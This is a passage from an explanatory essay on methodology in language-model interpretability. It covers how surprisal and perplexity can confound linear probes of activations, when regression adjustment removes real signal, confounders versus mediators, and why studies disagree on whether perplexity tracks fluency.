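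In G. and Lindsey's experiment, activations followed a curve as surprisal rose, so a straight line can also miss part of the effect. Suppose one number in the activation equals the square of surprisal, and three originals have surprisals of 2, 3 and 4. The best-fitting line leaves remainders of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, which average zero. If the editor makes every text moderately predictable, with a surprisal of 3, every rewrite has a remainder of −0.67. A probe can then use the remainders to help identify rewrites, even though both groups have the same average surprisal. Subtracting the average activation of human texts with similar surprisal would handle the curve, but requires many more texts.

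Regression adjusts only for what the researcher measures. If the last token's activation depends mainly on the surprisal of the previous few words, average surprisal over 300 tokens is a poor proxy and the correction will be too small.

### When adjustment removes everything

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a linear probe to tell whether a question given to Qwen3-14B called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, the probe was right 100% of the time. They then used regression to remove the effects of three variables from the activations: which benchmark the question came from, how many answer options it had, and how long the model's response was. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

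Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But they took all the deductive questions from one benchmark, the inductive ones from another and the abductive ones from a third, so the benchmark perfectly predicts the type of reasoning. Removing the benchmark's effect therefore makes the three groups' average activations almost identical, and a linear probe would fall to about chance even if the model did represent the three types of reasoning separately.

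They acknowledge that including the benchmark in the regression may have removed real signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length for future work. They also tried to change the model's type of reasoning by adding the difference between two groups to its activations. This worked no better than adding random directions ($p = 0.286$), but the test used at most 15 questions.

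The same problem arises if every positive review is an edit and every negative one is an original. Regressing out whether GPT-4o edited the text would remove sentiment from the activations along with the editor's style. No adjustment can separate two variables that always change together, so the researcher needs other data, such as control edits.

In another test, Sahoo and colleagues dropped the abductive questions, because these had two answer options and the others had four, and trained the probe again. The probe still separated the remaining two groups almost perfectly. Matching the number of options wasn't enough to prevent this, because the groups also differed in vocabulary, sentence structure and subject matter.

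Sahoo and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but perplexity matching has the same limitation. Matching on perplexity would have changed very little in Ardoin and colleagues' experiment, where the Llama models' summaries could be identified from activations but not from perplexity.

### Confounder or mediator

Before adjusting for surprisal, researchers have to decide why it differs between the groups. If the editor tidies a review while making it more positive, there are two causal paths from the edit to the activations:

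- editing → more positive sentiment → activations
- editing → lower surprisal → activations

The second path bypasses sentiment, so surprisal is a confounder. Removing its effect leaves the path that the researcher wants to study.

False statements are different. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" makes the sentence surprising because it is false, or at least because it conflicts with what the model has learned. The paths are now:

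- falsehood → activations
- falsehood → surprisal → activations

Surprisal mediates part of the effect of falsehood on the activations, so adjusting for surprisal removes that part. This makes sense if the question is whether the model represents truth separately from likelihood, as in Servedio and colleagues' test, but it would be a mistake when measuring the total effect of falsehood.

We can't tell from the data which diagram is right, because both produce the same correlation between surprisal and the label. In film reviews, differences in surprisal probably come from both the editor's general habits and the change in sentiment. Suppose a positive rewrite lowers average surprisal by 0.30 nats, while a control edit that preserves the sentiment lowers it by 0.20. The editor's habits then explain roughly 0.20, and the other 0.10 may come from praise being easier to predict than complaint.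 Matching the rewrite to the original on surprisal would remove both parts, whereas multiplying the slope by 0.20 instead of 0.30 would correct only for the editor's habits.

### Changing surprisal while sentiment stays the same

A researcher can test a finished probe directly, without a causal diagram of the training data, by keeping the probe fixed and applying it to texts that differ in surprisal but have the same sentiment. Human-written reviews with the same star rating are a good choice because no editor has altered them.

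Suppose the probe's "positive" score falls by 0.8 points for each additional nat of average surprisal among these reviews. If GPT-4o's edits lowered surprisal by 0.25 nats, that drop would account for about 0.2 points of the gap between edited and original texts. This would be a modest problem if the total gap were 1 point, but it would explain most of a 0.25-point gap.

Reviews with equal ratings can still differ in length, subject and style, so the slope may also reflect those differences. Altering the reviews gives more control, but typos can remove information and paraphrasing reintroduces the effects of editing. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

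Researchers can also reverse the usual relationship between likelihood and the property being studied in the training data. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed mean-difference directions from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A direction that mainly followed likelihood should then reverse the labels on ordinary sentences. From results on 25 models, they conclude that properties such as likelihood can't fully explain how activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This is a stricter test than Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on likely and unlikely passages, which showed how well a likelihood probe performs without establishing what a truth probe has learned.

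Li and Kim also tested probes on the word just before each grammatical error, where the sentences may differ in content but not yet in grammar. These probes performed within about three percentage points of chance, as expected if they detect grammar. For film reviews, a researcher could read activations after the editor has polished a few sentences of plot summary but before the first word of praise or criticism. A sentiment probe that already separates the original from the edited version at that point is probably detecting the editing.

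### Does perplexity measure fluency?

Two studies give very different impressions of how closely perplexity and fluency are related.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 short texts from 0 to 5. The texts came from GPT-4o and from methods that change tokens to produce a particular effect inside a model. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy (average surprisal with the sign reversed), so more predictable texts generally got higher fluency ratings.

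*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency. The paper studied ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, including steering, which changes the model's activations, for example by adding a vector. Steering towards "carrot" made one model repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is very predictable but hardly fluent. Fine-tuned models produced ornate phrases such as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which had high perplexity but read well.

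These results are compatible because the relationship isn't a straight line. Fluency is low for endless repetition, high for ordinary prose and low again for random words. Five invented texts are enough to produce both findings:

| Text | Perplexity | Fluency rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| One sentence, repeated | 2 | 0.5 |
| Plain prose | 15 | 5 |
| Ornate prose | 60 | 4.5 |
| Clumsy prose | 300 | 3 |
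| Random words | 3,000 | 1 |

The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency across all five is exactly 0. Without the repeated sentence, it is −1, because fluency falls with every increase in perplexity.

In *ContextBench*, many outputs from the token-changing methods resembled the last two rows, while steering often produced text like the first. Graham and colleagues were aware of the problem with repetition, and in their main results they counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, or a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100 if they measured it in nats.

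The studies also measured different things. Graham and colleagues compared individual texts using human ratings. Macocco and colleagues compared 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, and used an LLM to judge fluency. The LLM's judgements agreed fairly well with people's (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so using an LLM judge is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ.

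Neither correlation is much evidence about edited film reviews, which contain few endless loops or strings of random words. Within ordinary prose, perplexity may mostly reflect subject, slang and how unusual the wording is. A careless but conventional review could have the same perplexity as a polished one with a richer vocabulary. If the studied model's activations vary with polish, a probe trained on perplexity-matched text could still learn to detect it.

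Macocco and colleagues found a much better substitute for fluency in the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. It correlated with fluency at 0.81, largely because it detects repetition, but they doubt that it would pick up subtler problems. It would also be a poor choice here because LLM editors made the vocabulary of van Nuenen's stories much more varied, so the ratio would probably be higher for the rewrites whether or not they read better. A more reliable check would be to have people rate a sample of the matched pairs without telling them which version is the edit.
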